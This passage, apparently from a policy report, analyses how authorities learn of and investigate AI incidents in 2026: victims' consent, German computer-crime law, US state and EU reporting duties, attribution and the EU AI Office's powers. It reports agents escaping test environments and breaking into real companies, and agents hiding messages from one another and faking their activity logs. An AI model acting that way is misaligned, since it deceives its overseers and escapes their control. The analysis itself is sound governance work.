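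An inquiry also takes up staff time. After a break-in, the few people who understand the affected systems have to cut off access, change the credentials and work out what the intruder copied. Investigators will want to question the same people. Interviews delay the recovery, so an authority that investigates without consent may make the damage worse.

This could be serious for a small company. The payroll company may have two system administrators, and several authorities may write to them in the same week. Nguyen and colleagues list a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a coalition of state attorneys general and four individual attorneys general among those looking into the Hugging Face incident. The developer faces most of the pressure from those inquiries, but an affected party holds evidence that all of them could use.

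However, staff shortages are a reason to postpone interviews, but usually not to cancel the investigation. An authority can ask the company to keep its logs, then return a few weeks later. The investigation also overlaps with the company's recovery, since the company has to find out how the intruder got in before it can be sure of keeping it out. Hugging Face was reconstructing the attack for its own purposes while it recovered. Coordinating with other authorities and accepting an existing reconstruction would burden the company much less than seven separate demands for documents.

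### Secrets and the power of the state

Publishing an explanation of how an agent broke into a system shows attackers how to do the same if the vulnerability hasn't been fixed. The findings may also reveal a developer's test methods or system designs to competitors. A company that expects to lose such secrets has less reason to invest in developing them, so security and innovation both seem to be reasons to leave incidents alone.

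But keeping an incident quiet doesn't fix the vulnerability. Ben Colman, who runs a company that detects deepfakes, tells Bloomberg Government that when organisations hide security problems, only the attackers know about them. An authority can tell those able to fix a flaw before it informs the public. OpenAI reported the flaw behind the July takeover to JFrog, the maker of the affected product, about seven weeks before publishing its technical report. Trade secrets also matter less to a safety investigation than this argument implies, because the cause of a break-in may be a network setting or an ignored alert, neither of which would be of much use to a competitor.

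Even an authority that published nothing would be an attractive target for attackers if it collected details of unrepaired flaws at every major developer. This is a reason to collect less information, store it carefully, and perhaps inspect the most sensitive material on the developer's premises.

The broadest objection to overriding a wish for silence is that the state could abuse the power. A power to investigate incidents would let officials enter private research laboratories. Incidents are common in research that deliberately tests dangerous behaviour, and a broad definition of "incident" would give officials a reason to enter almost any laboratory at any time. They could use that access to punish a critic, help a favoured competitor or obtain capabilities for the military. Since a wish for silence is one of the few barriers to such access, officials should not be able to override it.

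The American debate in July 2026 shows why developers might worry. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give federal officials emergency authority to intervene in certain powerful AI systems. According to Buie-Moltz, the two members cited the incident. Timothy Laseter, another business professor whom Buie-Moltz interviewed, thinks the worst outcome would be for companies to hide vulnerabilities for fear that a report would automatically lead to punishment or "unwarranted shutdowns". Whether compulsion reduces reporting is an empirical question, but the concern about power would remain even if it did not.

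But refusing to create a safety investigator would not keep the state out. The FTC, the state attorneys general and the Senate are already investigating, with wider aims than finding the cause of an accident. A separate body with no power to fine a company or stop its research would add less to the state's control than those inquiries do. Thierer, who worries about burdensome disclosure rules, would accept a focused approach to critical incidents involving specific capabilities. The objection therefore remains strong against a power that any laboratory mishap can trigger, but is much weaker if the power requires harm outside the laboratory or evidence of a serious shared fault.

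### How criminal law treats a victim's silence

Criminal law has long dealt with victims who don't want a case. German prosecutors pursue most offences on their own initiative, but for some less serious ones they need a formal complaint from the injured party, according to *Die Verletzung des persönlichen Lebens- und Geheimbereichs* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2019), a briefing from the German parliament's research service.

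Unauthorised access to data falls between the two groups. Section 202a of the German *Criminal Code (StGB)* makes it an offence to gain unauthorised access to data meant for somebody else by overcoming a security barrier. The maximum penalty is three years in prison. Under section 205, the offence can be prosecuted only if the victim complains or the prosecutors consider it necessary to act because of a "particular public interest".

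Only the person with the right to control the data can complain. In a German version of the payroll case, that would probably be the payroll company, not the employees whose salaries the agent copied. According to the research service, the exception is meant to let prosecutors take account of third parties whose data the offence affected but who have no right to complain. It also cites the federal guidelines for prosecutors, under which a public interest usually exists if the offence disturbed the peace beyond the victim's own circle and prosecution is a present concern of the general public.

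German law used to give the victim more control over prosecution. In 2007, the Bundestag considered a bill to remove section 202a from the list of offences that always require a complaint. The present wording of section 205 appears in the Code as amended in November 2024. Parliament has amended other parts since, most recently in March 2026, according to an extract from the federal returning officer.

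Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Strafgesetzbuches* (2024), a reform drafted by the justice ministry, would leave the complaint rule unchanged. It would raise the maximum penalty for serious cases, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, to five years. It would also protect security researchers who enter a system without permission, if they intend to find and report a flaw and the intrusion is necessary to find it. Parliament does not seem to have passed it, since Gesellschaft für Informatik (2026), the German association of computer scientists, complained in August 2026 that the law still prevents outsiders from reporting flaws responsibly.

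The ministry faced a conflict much like the one over AI incidents. In its draft, it acknowledges that a commissioned security test is lawful because the owner consents, but argues that it can also be desirable to look for flaws without first asking everyone who might have a right to refuse. It addresses the conflict by limiting who hears about the result. The researcher must intend to tell the operator, the manufacturer or the federal cybersecurity office. Planning to publish the flaw on a personal website would not be enough.

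Austria gives victims more control than Germany does. According to JUSLINE's *§ 118a StGB Widerrechtlicher Zugriff auf ein Computersystem*, prosecutors need the victim's authorisation to pursue unlawful access to a computer system, and the provision has no public-interest exception. In the United States and the United Kingdom, the main computer-crime statutes don't require a complaint from the victim. American prosecutors could still have brought a case, for example, if Hugging Face had withdrawn its complaint.

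These rules do not transfer directly to AI incidents. Section 202a punishes intentional acts, so it may not apply to a developer whose agent broke in by accident. According to the German research service, the section protects the owner's interest in keeping others away from stored data, so it makes sense to ask the owner before prosecuting. A safety investigation mainly protects people who might be harmed by the next incident, and an authority that waited for the payroll company to complain would be seeking permission from a company that does not represent those people.

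The German exception is still a workable model. The victim's wish normally decides the matter, and an official has to find a specific public reason before overriding it. For AI incidents, a shared fault or an unidentified victim could be such a reason.

### Where the case for overriding is strongest and weakest

The case for overriding a wish for silence is strongest when there may be victims who don't yet know about the incident. An agent that published malicious software or collected passwords from many systems could have harmed people whom neither the developer nor the known victim has identified. The known victim cannot waive those people's interests, and the developer may be the only one with the evidence. Even an authority that generally respects private settlements should be able to check whether the developer looked properly for other victims.

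The case for overriding a wish for silence is also strong when the same cause could produce another incident, especially if it lies in something many developers use, such as a rented test environment or a popular software package. It also depends on how many others use it and whether they already know about the problem. An inquiry could have added more in May, when nobody had noticed the open connection, than after Irregular had warned its customers.

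The affected party's wish should count for more if the cause was specific to one developer and, according to the logs, there was only one victim. Suppose an engineer at the developer had mistyped a network address in a script that nobody else used, and the agent reached only the payroll company. Other developers would learn little from an inquiry, and exposure could still hurt the company. The authority might only need to check briefly that the developer has described the cause correctly, and could then leave the settlement in place.

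The case for overriding a wish for silence is weakest when an event was contained and had no outside effect. If a monitor stops an agent inside the test environment and the cause is a one-off mistake, there is no victim to find and little for anyone else to learn. An inquiry would mainly intrude on private research. Investigating every such event would also cover a great deal of ordinary safety testing, in which researchers provoke dangerous behaviour on purpose.

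But containment is sometimes temporary. Less than a week after OpenAI's staff discovered the July takeover of Artifactory, agents were attacking Hugging Face. An outside investigator who looked at the takeover on 6 July, before the break-in at Hugging Face, could have asked why the agents kept trying to get out.

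## How an authority learns of an incident

No authority knew of the Artifactory takeover on 6 July, so none could have asked OpenAI about it. In 2026, the first report of an incident rarely came from a developer that was legally required to make it. GovAI finds that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators.

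### The duty in three American states

As of July 2025, only China and the EU required developers of general-purpose AI to report incidents, according to Wei and Heim. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws. All three laws apply to frontier developers, meaning companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and use the same definition of a "critical safety incident".

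An event meets that definition only if it causes harm, or if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". The laws define catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of destroying more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. California's legislators chose this narrow scope. According to the San Francisco Public Press article *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, they weakened a hacking provision so that it applied only where physical harm occurred.

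California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. That period begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or earlier if it has learned enough to reasonably believe so (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*). Illinois' SB 315 also allows 72 hours from when the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. In all three states, the deadline shortens to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the developer must then tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

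When a reporting period starts matters as much as how many days it lasts. OpenAI explained its delay in the Medicare case by saying it was still validating the facts. A developer in California could argue that it has not discovered an incident until it has finished validating the facts. That argument would be harder in New York or Illinois, where a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start the reporting period.

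The reports can be very short. California and New York ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. In California, the penalty for failing to report is at most $1 million and applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York and Illinois allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

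### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". As quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, it says they must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

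The Act sets no number of days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply, does. The time runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved, and depends on the harm:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights (the numbers that determine how a model works)
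- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations

The Code also asks for an update at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. An authority that receives these reports should therefore learn much more than one that receives a Californian form. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, while Meta refused. Meta still has to comply with Article 55 but has not promised to meet the Code's deadlines.

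### Two federal bills

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would give developers seven days after discovering an incident to report it to the Department of Commerce, which would have 48 hours to pass the most serious cases to Congress. PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026) lists the reportable events, which include attempts by a model to evade human oversight, bypass safeguards or undermine its operator's control, as well as unauthorised access to weights and incidents involving cybersecurity or other threats to public safety.

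The bill covers attempts, so it would apply to some near misses. It would also apply to much ordinary safety research unless the final text excludes tests designed to provoke such attempts.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Their earlier discussion draft had allowed 15 days for a report, which the bill cut to 72 hours. Three of the bill's four reporting triggers require no harm: unauthorised access to weights, deception of the developer outside a test designed to elicit it, and loss of control of a model. Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The bill would also override the reporting rules in California, New York and Illinois. If a court struck down the federal duty but left the override in place, the country could have no reporting duty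 at all.

Neither bill had become law by 30 November 2026, when Fischer and Presta still found no clear federal duty to report.

| Rule | Deadline for an ordinary report | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
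| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours from reasonable belief | The state's emergency management and homeland security agency, and the Attorney General | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | In force; the AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Introduced, not law |
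| AI Incident Reporting Act | 7 days from discovery | Department of Commerce | Introduced, not law |

The Medicare case suggests how much these deadlines could matter. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August and emailed Services Australia on 10 September. If the incident had been reportable under all of these rules, and all had been in force, the report would have been due by 15 August in New York and Illinois, 17 August under the EU Code, 19 August under Moran's bill and 27 August in California.

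But none of those reports would have gone to Australia. California's law lets officials forward a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, and does not mention foreign governments or the affected party. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that the EU may share information with countries that sign confidentiality agreements. A developer could meet every deadline in the table without informing the affected party.

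### Four incidents under each definition

The next table applies the definitions to four incidents from 2026, as if every rule had been in force at the time. Most of the answers are judgements based on incomplete facts. After each answer, the table gives the phrase that decides it.

| Incident | California, New York and Illinois | EU AI Act and Code | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
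| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face | Probably not: "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Disputed: the Act's list of harms; the Code names "cyberattacks" | Probably: "loss of control" | Yes: bypassing safeguards |
| Gemini in three companies | No: no known deception "against the frontier developer" | Disputed, for the same reason | Unclear: "loss of control" | Probably: a cybersecurity threat |
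| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | No: no known deception and no injury | Disputed; the disruption was not "irreversible" | Unclear: "loss of control" | Probably: a cybersecurity threat |
| Claude's visa applications | No: no known deception and no injury | Probably not: no listed harm | Probably not: "loss of control" | Probably not: no evasion of oversight |

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the first case, a break-in, "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

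Arnold and Llerena had reached a more tentative conclusion in July. Since nobody was physically hurt, they considered only the deception category. The agents may have deceived OpenAI by trying to pass its test with stolen answers, or they may simply have used every available means to solve the task. The exception for tests "designed to elicit this behavior" probably did not apply, because ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking in a closed environment, not deception or an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet was the increase in catastrophic risk, since the break-in did limited financial damage and came nowhere near killing 50 people.

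The evidence of deception became stronger after both assessments. On 26 August METR reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, they did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Snow's conclusion may still be right, because the condition about catastrophic risk remains. But the definition has a problem, because the law requires a report only if the agents deceived OpenAI, and OpenAI needed weeks of investigation to learn whether they had. Arnold and Llerena make the general point that a law should not make reporting depend on information that reporting is supposed to produce.

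They would instead require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced capabilities in dangerous fields, or expose a security failure. A wider duty would produce more reports, many of them unimportant. To limit the burden, they suggest a simple notice at first and a fuller report once the developer has dealt with the incident or officials ask for one. They would also let companies cover many events in periodic, aggregated reports.

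Whether the FRONTIER Act covers most of these incidents depends on the meaning of "loss of control", which the bill does not define clearly. Agents that force their way out of a sealed environment have plausibly escaped their developer's control. But Gemini used an internet connection that somebody had left open, and attacked a company whose name matched its assigned target. OpenAI's agent in the Medicare case was allowed on the internet but not on the server. A developer could describe either event as a mistake about permissions. The visa applications are even harder to classify as a loss of control, because Anthropic had allowed the model to visit web pages and had not expressly told it not to submit forms.

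### The dispute over the EU definition

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, but it is unclear whether it had to. The Act counts an incident as serious if it "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four kinds of harm, and Fischer and Presta note that the break-in arguably led to none of them. Nobody died or was injured, no critical infrastructure stopped working, and there was no established infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of the definition's terms are vague or undefined, and that industry has criticised the definition for this.

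The European Commission takes a wider view, and its guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents. The Code's five-day deadline also covers them. But the guidelines do not bind a court, and a voluntary code cannot add a harm to the Act's list. A developer contesting the duty could also cite Article 2(8), which exempts research and testing on a model before its release, except for testing in real-world conditions. It is also unclear whether that exception covers a test that reaches the real world by accident.

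Even the Act's own words offer a reasonable argument for the Commission's reading. The protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU, so an agent that copies people's records may cause an infringement of the laws that protect that right. This argument would cover the salary records in the invented payroll case. It would help less with the real incidents, most of which did not expose personal data, according to Fischer and Presta.

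OpenAI may have reported only as a precaution. According to act legal, the Commission states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which makes a cautious report less risky. The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. If a similar developer chose not to report, the Office might have to establish that the event met the definition of a serious incident before it could penalise the developer for not reporting.

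### What Cruise left out

A duty to report also fails if the report omits the most important fact, as happened in 2023 with Cruise, a robotaxi subsidiary of General Motors. On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet.

Cruise reported the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, which requires operators of automated vehicles to report serious crashes promptly. Neither Cruise's first report nor its ten-day update mentioned that the car had dragged a pedestrian. The day after the crash, Cruise also met with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issued its permits. According to the DMV's suspension order, the footage Cruise showed ended when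 the car first stopped, and officials learned about the later movement from another government agency. The DMV then asked for the complete video, received it on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

Cruise maintained that it had shown officials the whole video. It hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm's January 2024 report found that employees had tried to play the full video at several meetings, but a poor internet connection had probably prevented officials from seeing all of it. The employees knew about the dragging but did not mention it because they were relying on the video to show it. The report also found that more than 100 people at Cruise had known about the dragging before the meetings.

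In 2024, Cruise paid penalties of $112,500 to California's utilities regulator and $1.5 million to NHTSA. That November, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000. These amounts were small for a subsidiary of General Motors. The suspension of its permit cost Cruise far more, because it could not run driverless cars in California without one. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

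Regulators discovered Cruise's omission because more than one agency was investigating the crash and the agencies talked to each other. There was also a video, and the crash happened on a public street with an injured woman who needed rescuing. An AI developer's test may leave no witnesses outside the company, and the developer needs no permit that a state could suspend. A statement as incomplete as Cruise's might also pass unnoticed under SB 53 because the law requires so little detail. The law does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but that might not cover an omission about an ordinary break-in.

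### Affected parties and the problem of attribution

Affected parties can tell an authority themselves, as Hugging Face did when it went to law enforcement. All three state laws also require a channel for the public to report critical safety incidents, but officials in California and New York must review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's. The reporting form also asks why the incident qualifies. An affected party can describe what happened on its own servers, but usually can't know whether an agent deceived the agent's developer.

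Sometimes the affected party has a reporting duty of its own. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that suffers a breach of personal data normally has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority. The payroll company would have to do this if it were European. The authority would learn from the company's notice that somebody had copied salary records, but perhaps not that the intruder was an AI agent, and almost certainly not whose agent it was.

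Tracing an attack to a particular developer is difficult because the victim and the developer each hold only part of the evidence. The victim's logs record network addresses, times, commands and the passwords the intruder used, while the developer's logs record what its agent was doing at those times. Unless someone compares the two sets of logs, neither party may know that they describe the same incident. An agent can also hide its origin without intending to by working through a rented server or an account it has broken into, because the victim's logs may then show an address belonging to the hosting company or to another victim.

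Recognising the model from an intruder's behaviour doesn't show whose agent it is either, because thousands of customers may use the same model and anyone can run one whose weights are public. Hugging Face learned whose agents had broken in only when OpenAI told it, and Transluce could not confidently attribute the attempts on the Canadian archives' website.

The authority may also have to find more than one developer. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises draft EU guidance on a separate duty for high-risk AI systems because it assumes that a single system causes each incident. Its example is pricing algorithms at German fuel stations, which reacted to one another and raised prices without explicit agreement. Each operator could truthfully report that its own system had worked as designed.

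GovAI recommends that reporting rules require more reliable attribution of agents. Agents could carry a verifiable identifier when they contact outside systems. This would help with an agent that strays through an open connection, if the developer adds the identifier where the agent can't change it. It would help less with an agent that has taken over its own environment or uses stolen accounts. An authority could also send the addresses and passwords from a victim's logs to every large developer and ask each one to search its records. This wouldn't depend on the agent's cooperation, but developers would have to keep those records and search them honestly.

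### Employees

An employee may be the only person outside management who knows of an incident and is willing to talk about it. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees for disclosures to the state's Attorney General or a federal authority, or to use contracts that prevent such disclosures. If an employee shows in court that a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the developer must show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Illinois has similar protections. Neither New York's Act nor the FRONTIER Act has a section on whistleblowers.

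California's whistleblower protection is as narrow as its duty to report. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must reasonably believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law. The payroll break-in is not a critical safety incident, so the developer does not violate the reporting duty by keeping quiet about it. A safety engineer at the developer who wanted to report the break-in would therefore have to argue that it reveals a catastrophic danger, or rely on California's general whistleblower law. The evaluation contractor's employee, who tipped off the authority in an earlier version of the example, doesn't work for a frontier developer and so seems to have no protection under the new rules.

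The EU channel is open to more people. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* describes a secure online inbox run by the AI Office for people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI, including contractors. They can write in any official EU language, follow the progress of their report and answer further questions without revealing who they are. Article 87 of the AI Act also extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to people who report infringements. However, if a report draws on a log that only four engineers have seen, their employer can narrow the source to those four even without a name.

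The AI Office runs two other channels, and neither suits a company like Hugging Face well. The general complaints tool excludes the obligations in Articles 53 to 55, so it does not cover a developer's failure to report a serious incident. The other channel covers that failure, but only companies that build their own AI systems on the developer's model can use it. The payroll company could use it if it had built its customer-service system on that model, but not if it had no relationship with the developer. Neither channel accepts anonymous complaints.

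GovAI's list of how the 2026 incidents came to light does not include reports from employees. Few employees may have come forward, or authorities may have kept their reports confidential.

### Outside evaluators, government testers and the press

Evaluators often see an incident before anyone else outside the developer. Irregular knew by late July that several companies' models had escaped through its test environments. The three state laws would not have required Irregular to tell anyone, because they place the duty to report on the developer. The FRONTIER Act would require roughly the five largest companies, but not smaller developers, to each retain a licensed verification organisation. That organisation would have 72 hours to refer certain dangers to the Secretary of Commerce.

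Evaluators are also limited to reporting on what they are allowed to examine. METR and Redwood Research agreed to look at 18 days of activity at OpenAI, from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had noticed irregular behaviour in May. According to Mission Local, they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated the incident.

Government testers such as AISI have their own logs and don't need anyone's permission to share their findings with the rest of the government. AISI learned of the attack on the open-source project because its test had caused it. These logs give a government good information about the tests it runs, but none about what developers do between tests.

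Journalists revealed some incidents that the formal channels missed, including the Gemini break-ins. According to Mission Local, Reuters reported in September that OpenAI's agents were linked to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed. An authority can act on news reports as well as on an official form. California's Attorney General announced an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in even though, in the view of the state's emergency office, OpenAI was not required to report it.

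## Powers that existing authorities can use without consent

California's Attorney General could open that investigation because the power to investigate does not depend on anyone's duty to report. Most of the authorities that took up the incidents of 2026 can likewise start asking questions without permission from the developer or the affected party, but they differ greatly in what they can demand and in the consequences of a refusal.

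### The EU's powers, step by step

The AI Act gives the European Commission powers over developers of general-purpose models, and the Commission's AI Office does most of the enforcement work. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three escalating powers, starting with requests for information. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, however, the AI Office regards technical compliance dialogues, in which officials and a developer discuss the developer's practices, as "a first tool of choice". It may use the formal powers if those talks are not enough.

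**Information requests.** *Article 91*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, lets the Commission demand the documentation that the Act requires a developer to draw up, plus any other information it needs to assess whether the developer complies. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The developer "shall supply the information requested". The Commission does not need an incident or a complaint to make a request.

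In the payroll case, the AI Office could therefore demand the agent's logs over both companies' objections, if the Act covers the model. But Article 91 applies only to the model's developer, so the AI Office could not use it against the payroll company, which holds the server logs, or the contractor that supplied the faulty test environment.

*Article 92*, in the European Commission's text, also lets the AI Office test a model itself, after consulting a board of member state representatives. The office may do this either when the answers to an information request were insufficient to assess compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, for example after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it.

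The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what this access can include. The Commission can ask for the model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, and for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. If it appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

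These powers allow broad testing of a model but are less useful for reconstructing an event. Evaluators with full access to OpenAI's model might discover that it tends to leave a test environment when a task is hard. But to learn why the on-call staff saw no need to stop the run on 27 June, the AI Office would have to request records under Article 91 or talk to the staff.

It is unclear whether the AI Office can compel a developer's staff to answer questions. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview company employees during investigations. However, Articles 91 to 93 mention neither interviews nor inspections, and a law firm's article on Mondaq ties interviews and inspections of premises to Article 75a, which concerns AI systems. Under the Act, a system is a product built on a model, such as a chatbot.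 The AI Office supervises a system if the same company developed both the system and the model. Since an agent is a model combined with tools that let it act, the AI Office might argue that an escaped agent is a system, which would let the office question the engineers, but this argument is untested.

*Article 93*, in the European Commission's text, lets the Commission request three kinds of measure from a developer. The first is complying with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and representation in the EU. The second is reducing a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. The third is restricting a model's availability on the market, or withdrawing or recalling it.

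The first of these does not cover Article 55, which contains the duties on safety and incident reporting. The Commission would apparently have to run an evaluation before it could require a safer test environment. A developer can also offer commitments during talks, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation allows interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and an infringement seems likely at first sight.

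Article 94 gives developers the same procedural rights that companies have under the EU's general rules on product inspections. An authority must give its reasons and normally has to hear the company before it acts.

**Fines under Article 101.** The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The European Commission's text of *Article 101* applies the same maximum to breaking the Act's rules, ignoring an information request, giving a misleading answer, refusing access to a model and disobeying a corrective measure. A developer that withholds a damaging log therefore risks as large a fine as for the breach the log might prove.

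Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The developer can then appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### How the Commission has used its powers

OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission on their July incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. An official said on 31 July that the Commission would see whether it needed to "follow up more formally". It could not yet do so, because its enforcement powers began two days later.

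In August, the first formal requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported them on the 26th. One set, sent to developers, was about security, independent outside testing and monitoring models after release. The other went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The requests covered general practices, even though they came soon after the break-ins.

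Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, convened the scientific panel on 9 October. On the panel's advice, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic that month for information about particular incidents, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Commission had found the companies' voluntary accounts inadequate. About ten weeks had passed since it gained the power to demand more.

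Press accounts differ on whether this is an investigation. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says the EU is investigating the two companies, as do Punto Informatico and Fischer and Presta. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* says the Commission is only requesting information and has not established a breach or imposed a penalty.

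The second description is more precise, because the legal step that can lead to a fine is the opening of proceedings, and the implementing regulation lets the Commission use its other powers before taking that step. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* likewise describes information requests as a preliminary step that can lead to investigations. In the ordinary sense of the word, officials who question two named companies about particular break-ins are already investigating them, and Virkkunen reportedly confirmed an investigation. In October, the AI Office was collecting evidence about the incidents, but there was no public sign that the Commission had opened proceedings against either company.

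Hardwareluxx adds that the Commission distinguishes simple requests from requests by formal decision and has not said which kind it sent. The difference could matter because a company may ignore a simple request. According to Mondaq, however, that distinction applies to AI systems. Under Article 91, which covers models, all requests are mandatory. If the October letters rest on Article 91, OpenAI and Anthropic have to answer them.

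According to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, the Commission also acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to submit a required report about an incident in May, in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. In another case, OpenAI's agents occupied a disused German-language wiki for two months and wrote roughly 18,000 posts there, partly to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the Commission confirmed receiving a report but would not say when it arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI sent it "without undue delay".

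Developers had to comply with the Act from August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until August 2026. OpenAI could also object to a fine for either delay by arguing that the Commission may not punish conduct from before then. The argument would not help a developer that gave a false answer to a request in October.

Staffing may limit the Commission more than the law does. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office had 145 employees in July, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The New Indian Express later put the total at around 125. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

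### Models still in testing

The Commission's powers would do little in many of these cases if the Act's exemption for research and testing before release covered them. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, tells Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around concepts such as placing something on the market. An unreleased model that breaks into a real server doesn't fit those concepts well.

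Four members of the European Parliament take the same view, arguing that the current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase" and leave Europeans unprotected. One of them, Brando Benifei, led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act. He has also said that the AI Office can restrict or recall dangerous models, which is consistent with this view because he was referring to models "placed on the EU market".

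The Commission rejects this view, although its officials have not all given the same reason. It told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". On that reading, a model in testing is covered even if it never escapes. But an official quoted by Punto Informatico said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, and that the Act would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as he believed had happened with Hugging Face. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, also said the Commission would enforce the rules during testing only if a loss of control affected the EU's internal market.

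Under the narrower reading, the developer would have no duty to secure its test environment until an agent had escaped from it. That reading would also exclude incidents outside Europe. If the agent in the Medicare case touched only Australian servers, it is hard to see how it affected the European market.

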